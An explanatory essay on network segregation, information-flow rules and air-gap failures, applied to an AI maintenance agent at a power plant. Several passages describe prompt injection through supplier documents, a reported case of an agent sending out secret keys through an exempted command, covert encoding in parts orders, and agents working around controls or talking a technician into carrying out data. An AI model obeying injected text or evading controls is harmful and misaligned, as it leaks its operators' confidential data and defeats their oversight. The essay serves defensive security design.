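# Network segregation for AI agents that handle sensitive data

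## What network segregation is, and what changes when the user is an AI agent

Network segregation means dividing an organisation's computers into separate networks and controlling what passes between them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies do this to stop secrets leaking, while power stations and railways do it to keep outsiders away from turbines and signals. Engineers in both settings assume that some software has faults and that some people are careless or dishonest, and they want a boundary that holds anyway. AI agents are language models that use tools to take actions such as running code, reading files or sending messages. Such a boundary is awkward to apply to them because the work people want from them often lies on both sides of it.

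### Domains, gaps and gateways

A security domain is a network or group of systems under one security policy. SIPRNet, the US Defense Department's network for Secret material, is a security domain, and so is the control network that runs the turbines at a power plant. Where two domains meet, the more protected one is the high side and the less protected one is the low side. The terms are relative, so SIPRNet is the high side in a connection with the internet and the low side in one with JWICS, the American network for Top Secret material.

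An air gap is the absence of any network connection between two domains. An analyst who has one computer on a secret network and another on the internet, with no cable or radio link between them, works across an air gap. Some intelligence staff have had as many as six computers on one desk for this reason. Data still crosses the gap because someone has to bring in software updates and take out results, usually on a disk or memory stick. The protection therefore depends on rules about what people carry.

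A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A power plant might send turbine temperatures through a diode to its office network, where engineers chart them, and no command can come back along the same link. Because the diode does not rely on software to judge what is safe, it passes everything sent in the permitted direction, whether harmless or not.

A guard is a gateway that inspects each item against a release policy before passing it between domains. A mail guard on a military network might check that the sender and recipient are both on an approved list, that the message's classification label permits release, and that any attachment is of an allowed type. A guard examines the information that a connection carries, whereas an ordinary firewall mainly controls which kinds of connection are allowed. Designers keep the guard's checking software small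 so that an outside evaluator can confirm that nothing bypasses it.

A cross-domain solution is an assured system, often combining diodes and guards, that controls transfer or access between domains. "Assured" means that evidence, usually from independent testing, shows the system does what its designers intended and fails safely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists the transfer of fixed-format messages between government and military systems as one typical use. Another is access without transfer, where a user opens several workspaces of different sensitivity from a single device. The guidance recommends blocking every flow by default and passing only known good data. It also warns against treating the job as finished after buying one appliance or installing one diode.

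### Two aims and two sets of rules

People segregate networks to keep secrets in (confidentiality) and to keep harmful input out (integrity). These goals are easy to confuse, but each has its own formal rules, dating from the 1970s, and the two sets of rules restrict the flow of information in opposite directions.

The confidentiality rules come from Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report for MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that does research for the government. Their model has subjects (people, or the programs acting for them) and objects (files and other stores of data), and each has a secrecy level. With sec(x) for the secrecy level of x, the rules are:

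- No reading up: a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if sec(*o*) ≤ sec(*s*).
- No writing down: a subject *s* may write to an object *o* only if sec(*s*) ≤ sec(*o*).

Under the reading rule, an officer with Secret clearance cannot open a Top Secret file. The writing rule was meant to guard against malicious software. If a cleared user runs a program with a hidden function, the program has the user's access and could copy what it reads into an unclassified file without the user noticing. The writing rule blocks that copy, whatever the user intended. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* gives a second reason for the rule: an honest person who knows both Top Secret and Secret facts cannot separate them neatly when writing a Secret report, so some of the more sensitive material may slip in.

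In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Ken Biba turned these rules round. The levels now measure how far people can trust a thing and how much damage tampering with it would do. With int(x) for the integrity level of x, Biba's strict policy is:

- No reading down: a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if int(*s*) ≤ int(*o*).
- No writing up: a subject *s* may write to an object *o* only if int(*o*) ≤ int(*s*).

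Under Biba's two rules, a program that sets safety limits for a turbine may not take figures from an unverified web page, and a program that reads web pages may not write to the safety limits. Biba also proved that information cannot reach a higher integrity level by passing through intermediaries. Suppose each subject *s*ᵢ in a chain reads object *o*ᵢ and then writes object *o*ᵢ₊₁. The two rules give int(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ int(*s*ᵢ) ≤ int(*o*ᵢ) at every step, so the last object cannot have a higher integrity level than the first. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that secrets cannot reach a lower security level under the rules of Bell and LaPadula.

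The right direction for a one-way link therefore depends on the aim. An intelligence agency that wants to protect its secrets points the diode inwards, from low side to high side, so that public reports can come in but nothing can go out. A power plant that wants to protect its machinery points the diode outwards, so that readings can leave but no commands can arrive. Neither choice achieves both aims. A malicious file can still enter the agency's network and do damage there, even if it cannot send anything out. Confidential designs can still leave the plant's network through the same link as the readings.

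When traffic flows in both directions, the two dangers combine, and a failure of integrity can lead to the loss of a secret. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists among its basic threats an attacker on the low side who sends malicious software to the high side to make it leak data back down the return path.

Applying both sets of rules in full does not help much. Ray (2018) points out in lecture notes for Colorado State University that a system using one label for both secrecy and integrity allows no flow between levels. A subject can read an object only if the object's level is neither higher nor lower than its own, so the two levels must be equal, and the same goes for writing. The remedy is to give everything two independent labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity. A public pump manual is then low on both, and a plant's own safety record may be high on both.

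### What an agent adds

Suppose a power plant installs an agent to help with maintenance. The agent reads confidential equipment histories, which record what has failed, when, and how hard the plant runs each machine. It also consults suppliers' documents from the internet and sends parts orders to outside firms. It does not operate the machinery, but a wrong part it orders could end up inside a pump. Operators are already considering this sort of installation. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with partners in six other countries, covers AI in the systems that run physical equipment. CISA expects gains in efficiency and decision-making, and lists AI that bypasses safety processes among the risks.

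Plants have long trusted human planners to do the same job. An agent differs first in how it reads. If a pump manual contained a sentence telling the reader to send the plant's failure records to some address, a planner would find it odd and carry on, but an agent might comply. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as an instruction. It works because a language model takes in its operator's instructions and the manual's contents as a single stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly got past attempts to mark the boundary between the two. The paper acknowledges that better-trained models can cut successful attacks substantially. It also claims that a persistent attacker will always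 get past defences inside the model. That is a conjecture, but a plant with sensitive data would be unwise to assume it is wrong.

Biba's MITRE report contains two looser policies that fit this situation. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. After it reads *o*, the new int(*s*) is the smaller of int(*s*) and int(*o*). The report describes this as disagreeable in practice, because a program can lock itself out of files it needs to change and regain access only by restarting. The maintenance agent would have to start a fresh session after reading each supplier's web page. Under the "ring" policy, the program may read anything and keep its level, provided that it checks what it reads and someone verifies that it does so properly. An agent that browses freely and then places orders is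 in effect running under the ring policy without the verification, since nobody yet knows how to prove that a language model will ignore instructions in what it reads.

The second difference is that the agent holds sensitive data and untrusted text in the same context, which is everything the model takes as input when it produces its next step. The textbook's point about the honest official applies even more strongly here. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output needs every label carried by any of its inputs. Once the agent has read one confidential equipment history, everything it writes afterwards must therefore be treated as confidential. Information flow control means labelling data by origin and permitted readers, and checking those labels before the data is used or sent. Newer designs such as CaMeL apply it within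 the agent so that not every output needs every input's label.

The agent can also cause egress, which is traffic leaving a protected environment. The plant wants the parts orders to go out, but other egress can reveal information too. When the agent searches the web for a replacement seal for a particular pump, the search reveals to someone outside which pump has trouble. Even a small permission can let data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case involving Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. The product asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its designers had exempted one such command. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to send out secrets, such as access keys, through that command.

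A transitive path is a route out of an environment through a service that the environment is allowed to reach. Suppose the plant blocks the agent from the internet but lets it use an internal document server, and that server fetches pages from the internet on request. The agent then has internet access through the server. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be sufficient but impractical. Lampson's workable rule was that any untrusted program called by a confined program must be confined too. To follow that rule, the plant has to list every service that the agent can reach, and every service that those services can reach in turn.

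Lampson also coined the term "covert channel" for a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. For example, one program can signal a one by working the processor hard and a zero by leaving it idle, while a second program measures how fast the machine runs. Designers can slow such channels but can seldom eliminate them. The US Defense Department's target for ordinary operating systems was about one bit per second. That rate may be tolerable for a one-megabyte file, which would take about three months to leak, but not for a 256-bit encryption key, which would take just over four minutes.

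A channel meant to carry information can also carry data it shouldn't. In Lampson's example, the program's owner must see a copy of the customer's bill, so the program can encode the customer's data in the amounts. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The maintenance agent's parts order can leak data in the same way. If the order has a free-text box for notes, the box can hold a whole equipment history. If the agent may only choose one of a thousand catalogue numbers and a quantity from one to ten, there are 10,000 possible orders, and each can carry at most a little over 13 bits.

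A hundred such orders could still carry about 166 characters of text, and a guard that checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in their survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, that a single action by an agent can look harmless when the whole sequence is not. Filters that search for forbidden words do little against deliberate encoding, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns, and a gateway that handles complex file types can only slow a hidden leak.

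An AI agent can also act faster than people can review its actions. A supervisor can read the handful of requests that an employee sends in a day, but an agent can send far more, and it may have finished carrying out an injected instruction before anyone reads the first request. It may look for routes that its operators did not intend. Older threat models include the deceived insider, which is a fair match for an agent under prompt injection. They offer less guidance on an insider whom nobody has deceived but who, when one service rejects a request, tries every other service within reach until one accepts it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that worked around technical controls with no human directing them, and calls for safeguards that operate at the agents' own speed.

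*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection that no boundary will contain a sufficiently capable agent. It replies that known failures came from boundaries that left some services or permissions unchecked, so they do not show that containment is hopeless. This seems right as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on whoever lists the routes to find them all, and the paper concedes that a complete boundary is difficult to build when the agent depends on large, general-purpose services. Its main recommendation is to treat the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats any program, and to have another mechanism check every request it makes.

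### The maintenance agent under both sets of rules

Giving each item separate labels for secrecy and integrity shows why the maintenance agent is a hard case.

| Item | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment history | High | High |
| Supplier's document from the internet | Low | Low |
| Parts order | Must be low, since an outside firm reads it | Must be high, since the plant pays for the part and fits it |
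| Anything the agent writes after reading both sources | High | Low |

The last two rows give opposite rules. Bell and LaPadula's rules forbid an agent that has read the histories from writing to an outside firm, so the agent cannot send the order. Biba's rules forbid an agent that has read a supplier's web page from writing anything the plant relies on, so the agent should not have composed the order either.

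Dropping one of the agent's tasks would ease the conflict. An agent that never saw the histories would have little to leak. One that never read suppliers' documents would read far less text written by outsiders, though a contractor's notes in the histories could still contain some. If the agent only drafted orders and had no outside connection, a person could check each draft before it was sent. But the plant wants all of the work done, so it has to make an exception to the rules somewhere.

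Defence organisations have dealt with such exceptions for decades. An analyst who edits a Top Secret document down to a Secret one is writing down as part of the job. Real systems allow this by designating certain people and programs as trusted to break the rule, but the Bell-LaPadula model doesn't specify how to choose or protect them. The maintenance agent is the obvious candidate because it has read everything and has the context for the order, but it is also the only component that a sentence in a pump manual can redirect.

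## How removable media crossed air gaps at US Central Command and Natanz

The usual exception to an air gap is a person who carries data across it on a memory stick or disc. Three failures of this arrangement came to light between 2008 and 2010. Malicious software reached classified US military networks, another program damaged machinery at an Iranian uranium plant, and an American soldier carried hundreds of thousands of classified files out.

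### The 2008 infection of US military networks

SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, works much like a private internet, with web pages and search engines. Two senior Pentagon officials, Takai and Ferguson (2011), told the Senate in their *Joint Statement for the Record* that it had about 2,000 locations and 400,000 to 500,000 users, each with a Secret clearance. The military physically protected every connection and used encryption to isolate the traffic from other networks.

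Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, notes that SIPRNet and the Top Secret network, JWICS, both had very thin connections to the public internet, so strictly speaking neither was air-gapped. For everyday work the separation still seems to have felt like an air gap, and people carried data across it by hand. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon computer networks attacked* that officers in Iraq and Afghanistan used flash drives constantly, and that many wore them on lanyards round their necks, loaded with crucial information.

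In the autumn of 2008, a malicious program called agent.btz spread through US military networks on removable drives. The Pentagon gave few details until August 2010, when it released *Defending a New Domain*, a magazine article by Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn. Lynn (2010) wrote that the infection began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code copied itself onto a network belonging to US Central Command, the headquarters for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and spread unnoticed on both classified and unclassified systems. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

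A month later, in a talk that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, Lynn explained that somebody had been using a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified networks to the classified ones. Until then, he said, the Pentagon had not believed that anyone could penetrate its classified networks. Nobody had to break the encryption, because the military allowed staff to use removable drives on both kinds of network.

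The transfer followed Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules, since the data was moving to a higher classification level. But Biba's integrity rules would have forbidden it, because nobody had vouched for the drive's contents.

US Strategic Command, which oversaw the defence of military networks, banned flash drives in November 2008. The clean-up, called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months by Shachtman's account. The military's poor knowledge of its own equipment probably slowed the work. General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how staff had configured them, and he still had no answer more than a month later. New variants of the program were still troubling US networks in June 2011, according to the Reuters reporters Stewart and Wolf.

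The ban made it harder to share information in the war zones. Garamone (2010), in *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans*, reports that computer users "had to turn to alternative means" of moving data between machines. In February 2010, after 15 months, Strategic Command allowed limited use of removable drives again. Units could use only drives that the government had bought and inventoried, only for essential missions, and only with an approving authority's consent. Kits for scanning and filtering went first to units in Afghanistan. The new rules covered computers on the unclassified network as well as SIPRNet and JWICS, Inside Defense reported, though the Army kept its own ban for the time being.

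Some of the demand for the drives may have been habit. Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, Strategic Command's deputy commander, told Garamone that people had trained themselves to work without the drives and that some commanders might choose to continue doing so.

The infection also helped to produce US Cyber Command. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered its creation in June 2009, and it began operations in May 2010. Stewart and Wolf attribute the order to Buckshot Yankee, and an article by U.S. Cyber Command (2020) describes the intrusion as a warning that Gates took seriously. But the command's longer official account, *Our History*, begins with exercises and task forces of the 1990s and does not mention the infection. Warner, in *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, adds that the modest successes of two existing task forces had helped to persuade Gates in 2008 to put them under one commander. The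 infection probably hastened a merger that was already likely.

### Doubts about who did it and what got out

Lynn attributed the code to a foreign intelligence agency and told the Council on Foreign Relations that the government had identified the agency but would not name it. Some of the people who had cleaned up the networks were unconvinced. They told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but that this proved little about who had used it this time. The program was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk in 2007, so it seems a weak choice for a spy service attacking the Pentagon.

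When Shachtman raised this with Lynn, Lynn agreed that the program was not especially capable. He said that if something so modest could compromise the military's networks, the Pentagon clearly needed a new strategy. That is a good argument for the new strategy, but it is not evidence of who wrote or planted the code.

Later reporting did not settle the matter. Stewart and Wolf found that experts inside and outside the government strongly suspected Russian intelligence, though their sources did not explain why. Jeffrey Carr, a consultant on Russian and Chinese cyber strategy, saw signs of Chinese origin in a sample of the code, but added that a Russian operator would have had good reason to use foreign software. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) notes that some researchers attribute the program to Turla, a well-known espionage group, while others disagree. Lynn had access to classified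 forensic work, so his statement deserves some weight. Still, nobody has published evidence that would let an outsider tell whether this was a deliberate operation or a common worm that someone carelessly brought in on a drive.

There is even less evidence that any data got out. Lynn wrote that the infection created a position from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers. The Associated Press (2010) noted that he did not disclose which secrets, if any, had been taken. An officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the program had collected, whether that information got out and who received it.

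Sceptics had another reason to doubt a theft, because the classified networks' links to the internet were so limited that an intruder might never have learned the program was there. But people also carried drives back to unclassified networks, and data could have left on those. Code certainly got into the classified networks, but no public evidence shows that data got out. The separation may have protected the networks' secrets even though it failed to protect their integrity.

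### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin gas at very high speed. The computers that controlled them had no connection to the internet. In June 2010 a Belarusian security company discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at Siemens industrial control equipment. Its makers had probably begun work on Stuxnet by 2005. Independent analysts later found that the equipment it was built to disrupt matched the arrangement of centrifuges at Natanz.

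Researchers found that Stuxnet could spread on USB drives. The control network at Natanz was isolated, so the program most likely entered on a drive or a visiting engineer's laptop. Who carried it in is disputed. The earliest infections researchers could trace were at a handful of Iranian firms, most of them in industrial automation, so a contractor may have brought it in unknowingly. Journalists have since reported that Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer to help get it inside. Both accounts could be true, since Stuxnet went through several versions.

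The extent of the damage is also uncertain. Iran's president said in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The institute based its estimate on international inspectors' records, which showed Iran taking an unusual number of machines out of service around the end of 2009. These centrifuges often broke down even without sabotage, so the records don't show exactly how many Stuxnet destroyed. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising through 2010, and analysts disagree about whether the attack significantly delayed the nuclear programme.

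Press reports have long described Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli operation, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. A criminal case came close to confirming the American role. In 2016, General James Cartwright pleaded guilty to lying to FBI agents after he told a reporter about a covert US cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. President Obama pardoned him in January 2017, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Obama commutes Chelsea Manning's prison sentence* (2017).

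The main worry at Central Command was that secrets might leave, but the attackers at Natanz could do harm without getting any data out, because their code acted on the machinery. Limiting what leaves a plant does little to prevent such harm, and a well-defended network connection does not help much either if somebody can carry a drive inside.

### An authorised user with a compact disc

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had a security clearance and a SIPRNet terminal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011), investigators suspected her of copying State Department cables and other classified files from the network onto a compact disc. WikiLeaks released thousands of records of the war in Afghanistan in July 2010 and 400,000 from Iraq in October, then began releasing the diplomatic cables in November.

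At her court-martial, Manning pleaded guilty to ten charges and not guilty to twelve others (Manning, 2013, *Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry*). The court sentenced her to 35 years in prison. A White House commutation order (2017) reduced that to time served plus 120 days.

Manning copied the war records in early 2010, while flash drives were still banned. The ban was a response to malicious code that had come in on flash drives. It still allowed compact discs, and Manning carried the files out on one. Units needed some way to write files because they had to pass data from SIPRNet to the networks of allied forces and to weapons systems.

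After the first release the Pentagon ordered two internal studies. Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that the studies found units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and the department had little ability to notice unusual behaviour on its classified networks. The quickest remedy was to stop most computers from writing to removable media, and by March 2011 the Pentagon had done so on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines. On the machines that could still write, software reported each write as it happened, and strict controls applied, such as kiosks that needed two people to operate. The network had more than 400,000 users, so tens of thousands of machines may well have kept that ability, but the Pentagon now knew which ones they were.

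The other half of the problem was how much one person could read. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government had made it much easier for agencies to see each other's information, and a SIPRNet search could return links from any connected network that granted the user access. Large amounts of data had few or no access controls. The Pentagon planned to issue 500,000 smart cards so that systems could identify each user and check their role. Manning was an intelligence analyst, and Takai and Ferguson acknowledged that such controls would do less to restrict people in that role. The controls might keep a financial analyst out of most intelligence reports, but a general intelligence analyst would still need access to enormous amounts of data to do the job.

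### ESET's survey and the GoldenJackal group

ESET tested whether Agent.btz and Stuxnet were unusual in travelling on removable drives by comparing all 17 malware frameworks then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together, and some of the 17 were 15 years apart. ESET used its own analyses and those published by more than ten other organisations. It had no samples of three frameworks, which it knew only from leaked documents.

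All 17 were built for espionage and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. At least one also carried out sabotage. About half could only carry information out, while the rest could also bring instructions in. Most relied on an infected computer on the connected side and on staff who moved drives between the two sides without knowing what was on them. In a few cases, the evidence pointed to a collaborator on site. Laboratory researchers have shown that isolated computers can also leak data through emissions such as sound, heat and radio waves, but ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used them.

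The seventeen-out-of-seventeen result is striking, but the sample somewhat favours it. Security companies find new malware largely through reports from computers that run their products, and isolated machines send no such reports. ESET acknowledges this blind spot, and several of the frameworks had been active for years before anyone exposed them. When a drive is also plugged into a connected computer, defenders have a chance to notice the malware. A method that never involved a connected computer would be harder to find, so it could be missing from the sample. ESET also counted only malware with a hidden channel between the isolated system and the attacker, which excludes cases like Manning's. Even so, its advice to deal with drives before worrying about exotic methods seems sound.

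ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a later case, in which an espionage group targeted air-gapped computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus. ESET detected the group's tools there in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. As in the earlier cases, the tools crossed the air gap on USB drives. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group repeatedly targeted a government organisation in a European Union country with a different set of tools. ESET considers it very unusual for one group to use two separate toolsets against air-gapped systems within five years. It believes the group was very likely after confidential files, but does not report which files, if any, were lost. *Mind the (air) gap* (Porolli, 2024), which summarises a conference talk by the ESET researcher who analysed the tools, mentions only one earlier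 public description of the group. That description dates from 2023, when the group had been active for at least four years.

An air gap still keeps many attackers out. ESET says that crossing one takes far more resources than breaking into a connected network, and it links every known malware framework for doing so to the kind of well-organised group that governments typically sponsor. There is also no list of the air gaps that held, because attacks that never happened go unreported. But people who have to work on both sides of a gap will find a way to move data and software across it. If their organisation doesn't provide one, they will improvise, and the organisation may not learn how they do it until something goes wrong.

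### The maintenance agent behind an air gap

Suppose the power plant puts its maintenance agent and the confidential equipment histories on a dedicated computer, on an isolated network with no route to the internet. A sentence hidden in a pump manual can no longer make the agent send those histories to a stranger's server. But the agent still needs manuals and software updates, and someone has to get the parts orders to the suppliers.

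| What has to cross | Direction | What could cross with it | What a check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' manuals | In | Malicious code, or text that the agent takes as an instruction | A malware scan may find the code but has no reason to object to the text |
| Software and model updates | In | A change made before the supplier shipped the update | Proof that a file came from the supplier does not show that the supplier's own systems were clean |
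| Parts orders | Out | Details from the equipment histories | A reviewer can judge a short order but probably not a large technical file |

For the manuals, the plant could follow the advice ESET published with its survey. It would disable USB ports on every machine that can do without them, clean each drive before anyone plugs it in, and block programs from running directly off a drive. These precautions are sensible against malicious software, but they don't stop prompt injection, because the harmful item is an ordinary sentence in a valid document. Someone would have to inspect the imported file's text as well as its type, which is harder, though some guards attempt it.

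An agent that followed such a sentence would have no network to send the histories over and could not plug in a drive, but it could ask a technician to do so. Suppose it reports that a supplier needs a diagnostic file before it can recommend a replacement part. A technician who carries orders out every day might well take that file too, and it could contain the histories. The technician would then be a transitive path. Requiring two people to approve each transfer would help if the second person could read and understand what was leaving. That is realistic for a one-page order, but a second approval would add little protection if the file held several thousand lines of machine readings.

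Updating the agent carries the same kind of risk as at Natanz. If outside contractors maintain its software, their laptops and drives are part of the network boundary, even if the plant's network diagram doesn't show them. The model is even harder to check because it is a very large file of numbers that no engineer can read through. An agent with corrupted software could also do damage without any data leaving the plant, for instance by recommending the wrong seal for a high-pressure pump.

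The agent would also increase the number of transfers between the two networks. A human planner may want a few new documents a week, but an agent that checks every machine against its supplier's latest notices could request hundreds. Staff who spend their mornings carrying drives will look for something quicker, such as moving a laptop between the networks or connecting them with a temporary cable. This is a guess, but a fairly safe one given that officers wore flash drives around their necks.

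An air gap could suit the agent if the plant can tolerate delay. Staff might bring in a fixed set of manuals once a week through a single checking station and send orders out as short forms that a person reads and retypes. To find out whether a part is in stock, the agent would have to wait for somebody to carry the question out and the answer back. That delay may be acceptable for planned overhauls, but it probably isn't when a pump has just failed, which is when staff are most likely to improvise a way across the gap. A plant that expects such emergencies would do better to build a crossing for them in advance, perhaps with one-way hardware instead of carried drives.

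## Data diodes at nuclear power plants

On 25 January 2003, a self-copying program called Slammer infected computers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, through a network connection that a contractor had set up. It disabled two systems that operators used to monitor the plant, but the systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. Federal rules already required plants either to isolate their safety systems or to limit them to sending data. A data diode enforces the send-only option in hardware.

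### The Slammer worm at Davis-Besse

Slammer spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. FirstEnergy Nuclear, which ran Davis-Besse, had a firewall between its corporate network and the outside world, set to block the kind of traffic that carried the worm. A 2003 information notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explained how the worm bypassed the firewall. A consultant who supplied FirstEnergy with software had a leased line that connected to the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's company, travelled over the line to the corporate network, and spread from there to the plant network.

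The plant's computers slowed during the morning as the worm's traffic filled the network. By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a panel that shows the readings they would most need in an accident, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which stayed down for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

The NRC decided that the event was not significant because the control and protection functions had kept working. In its 2003 press release, it also cited the rule on isolated or send-only safety systems. The worm did not affect the operators' analogue backup for the safety display, according to a news report forwarded by the mailing list Information Security News. The reactor was not running, because FirstEnergy had shut it down in February 2002 after workers found a hole in the steel cap of the reactor vessel, CBS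 News reported.

Markey (2003), a congressman from Massachusetts, disputed the NRC's view in a letter to its chairman. He suggested that regulators had introduced the safety display because monitoring equipment failed in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and asked how a plant could lose the display without affecting safety. The chairman had told him that the reactor contained no fuel at the time. Markey replied that future computer worms would not attack only defueled plants.

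He was right that it was luck that the reactor had no fuel. The send-only rule would have protected the safety systems of a running reactor too, but it applied only to equipment that the NRC formally classed as safety-related. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that the two failed systems fell outside that class, even though operators regularly use them to follow pressure and temperature during accidents. In a real emergency, the crew would have had to rely on the backup instruments.

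In February 2002, almost a year before the worm, the NRC had issued a security order that alerted plants to outside connections that bypassed their protections, like the contractor's line. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order but did not tell the engineers who looked after the plant's computers. Those engineers also did not know about a Microsoft fix for the database fault, which had been available for six months. Afterwards FirstEnergy began documenting every outside connection, put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks, and set up a process for reviewing and installing fixes. The NRC told Markey that the company had not broken any requirement, which he took as a sign that the requirements needed changing.

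### The cyber security rule and Regulatory Guide 5.71

The NRC changed its rules six years later. Its 2009 rule, 10 CFR 73.54, gave operating plants until November of that year to submit a cyber security plan. eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires a plant to provide "high assurance" that it has protected the computers and networks used for its safety, security and emergency preparedness functions. The rule also covers any supporting equipment that could harm those functions if compromised, which probably includes monitoring displays like the ones that failed at Davis-Besse.

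The rule sets a result and lets each plant choose how to achieve it, and it does not mention diodes. Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one approach that the NRC's staff will accept, and the industry has its own guide. The NRC announced the first revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023).

The NRC's 2022 draft of that revision describes an example of an acceptable design with five concentric levels of increasing security. Level 4, the innermost, holds the safety and security systems and their supporting equipment. Data may flow only outwards from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The draft's preferred way to enforce this is with hardware, using a transmitter in the more secure level and a receiver in the less secure one. In a plant built this way, a worm on the corporate network would have no network path into the two inner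 levels.

Under the draft, plants are to forbid devices at lower levels from starting communication with critical devices at higher ones, but exceptions are allowed if the plant justifies them and analyses the risk. An exception between the outermost levels may do little harm, but one at the boundary of Level 3 or Level 4 would restore the inward path that the one-way link was meant to remove.

The draft also warns that a diode alone does not satisfy the rule, because harmful code can arrive with a supplier's equipment, on a portable drive, over a wireless link or through someone on site. The NRC therefore treats hand-carried media as an indirect connection and expects a plant to protect an unconnected computer as diligently as a networked one. Plant staff should also trace each of a critical device's connections to its end and resolve any undocumented ones. Such a search might well have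 found the consultant's line at Davis-Besse.

Software updates have to travel inwards, which the diode blocks. The draft allows another route if the plant makes sure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way. Those checks would catch a common worm but would be much less useful against something like Stuxnet, which no malware scanner recognised when it first reached Natanz.

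In June 2026 the NRC proposed loosening these requirements. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would remove about 19% of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, so that the guide focuses more on safety and security and less on general computer hygiene. Companies applying to build reactors could choose between 10 CFR 73.54 and a newer rule, 10 CFR 73.110, which scales protection to the harm an attack could cause. A draft of the revised guide appears in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026). A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 11 January 2027 as the date for the final rule.

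According to the NRC's proposal, no plant has ever filed a notification under the agency's special rule for cyber security events. Plants reported incidents through the older channels for safety and security events instead, so the lack of notifications doesn't mean there were no incidents. The proposal would leave only the older channels.

Outside the nuclear industry, American operators usually turn to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The third revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published in 2023, covers the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. It recommends dividing networks by how critical their functions are, and placing a buffer network between the control systems and the office so that no traffic passes directly between them. It describes one-way gateways as an option where data only needs to leave. Although Coleman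 is a vice-president of the diode manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense, he describes the agencies' advice as layered, with diodes working alongside perimeter controls, monitoring and incident response plans.

### How a diode carries data

Most diodes send data as light through an optical fibre, with a light source on the sending side and a detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no detector, so nothing can travel back, whatever software either computer is running. Hobbyists have built working diodes from a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary parts. Many standard network cards don't transmit until they detect light from the far end, so a builder may have to supply that light from a spare source on the sending side.

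Getting normal software to work over such a link is harder. Suppose a plant wants its office engineers to see turbine temperatures. Inside the plant, a database called a historian stores the readings, and the data then travels as follows.

1. The historian sends new readings to a computer called a proxy, which is also inside the plant. They use an ordinary two-way connection, and the proxy confirms that it has received the readings.
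2. The inside proxy ends that conversation. It takes out the data, cuts it into small numbered packets, and adds a checksum to each one, which is a short code that the receiver can use to detect damage.
3. The transmitter sends the packets down the fibre, and the inside proxy gets no reply.
4. A second proxy, outside the plant, discards damaged packets, puts the rest in order and notes any missing numbers.
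5. The outside proxy opens its own two-way connection to a second database and writes the readings there. This replica is what the office engineers consult.

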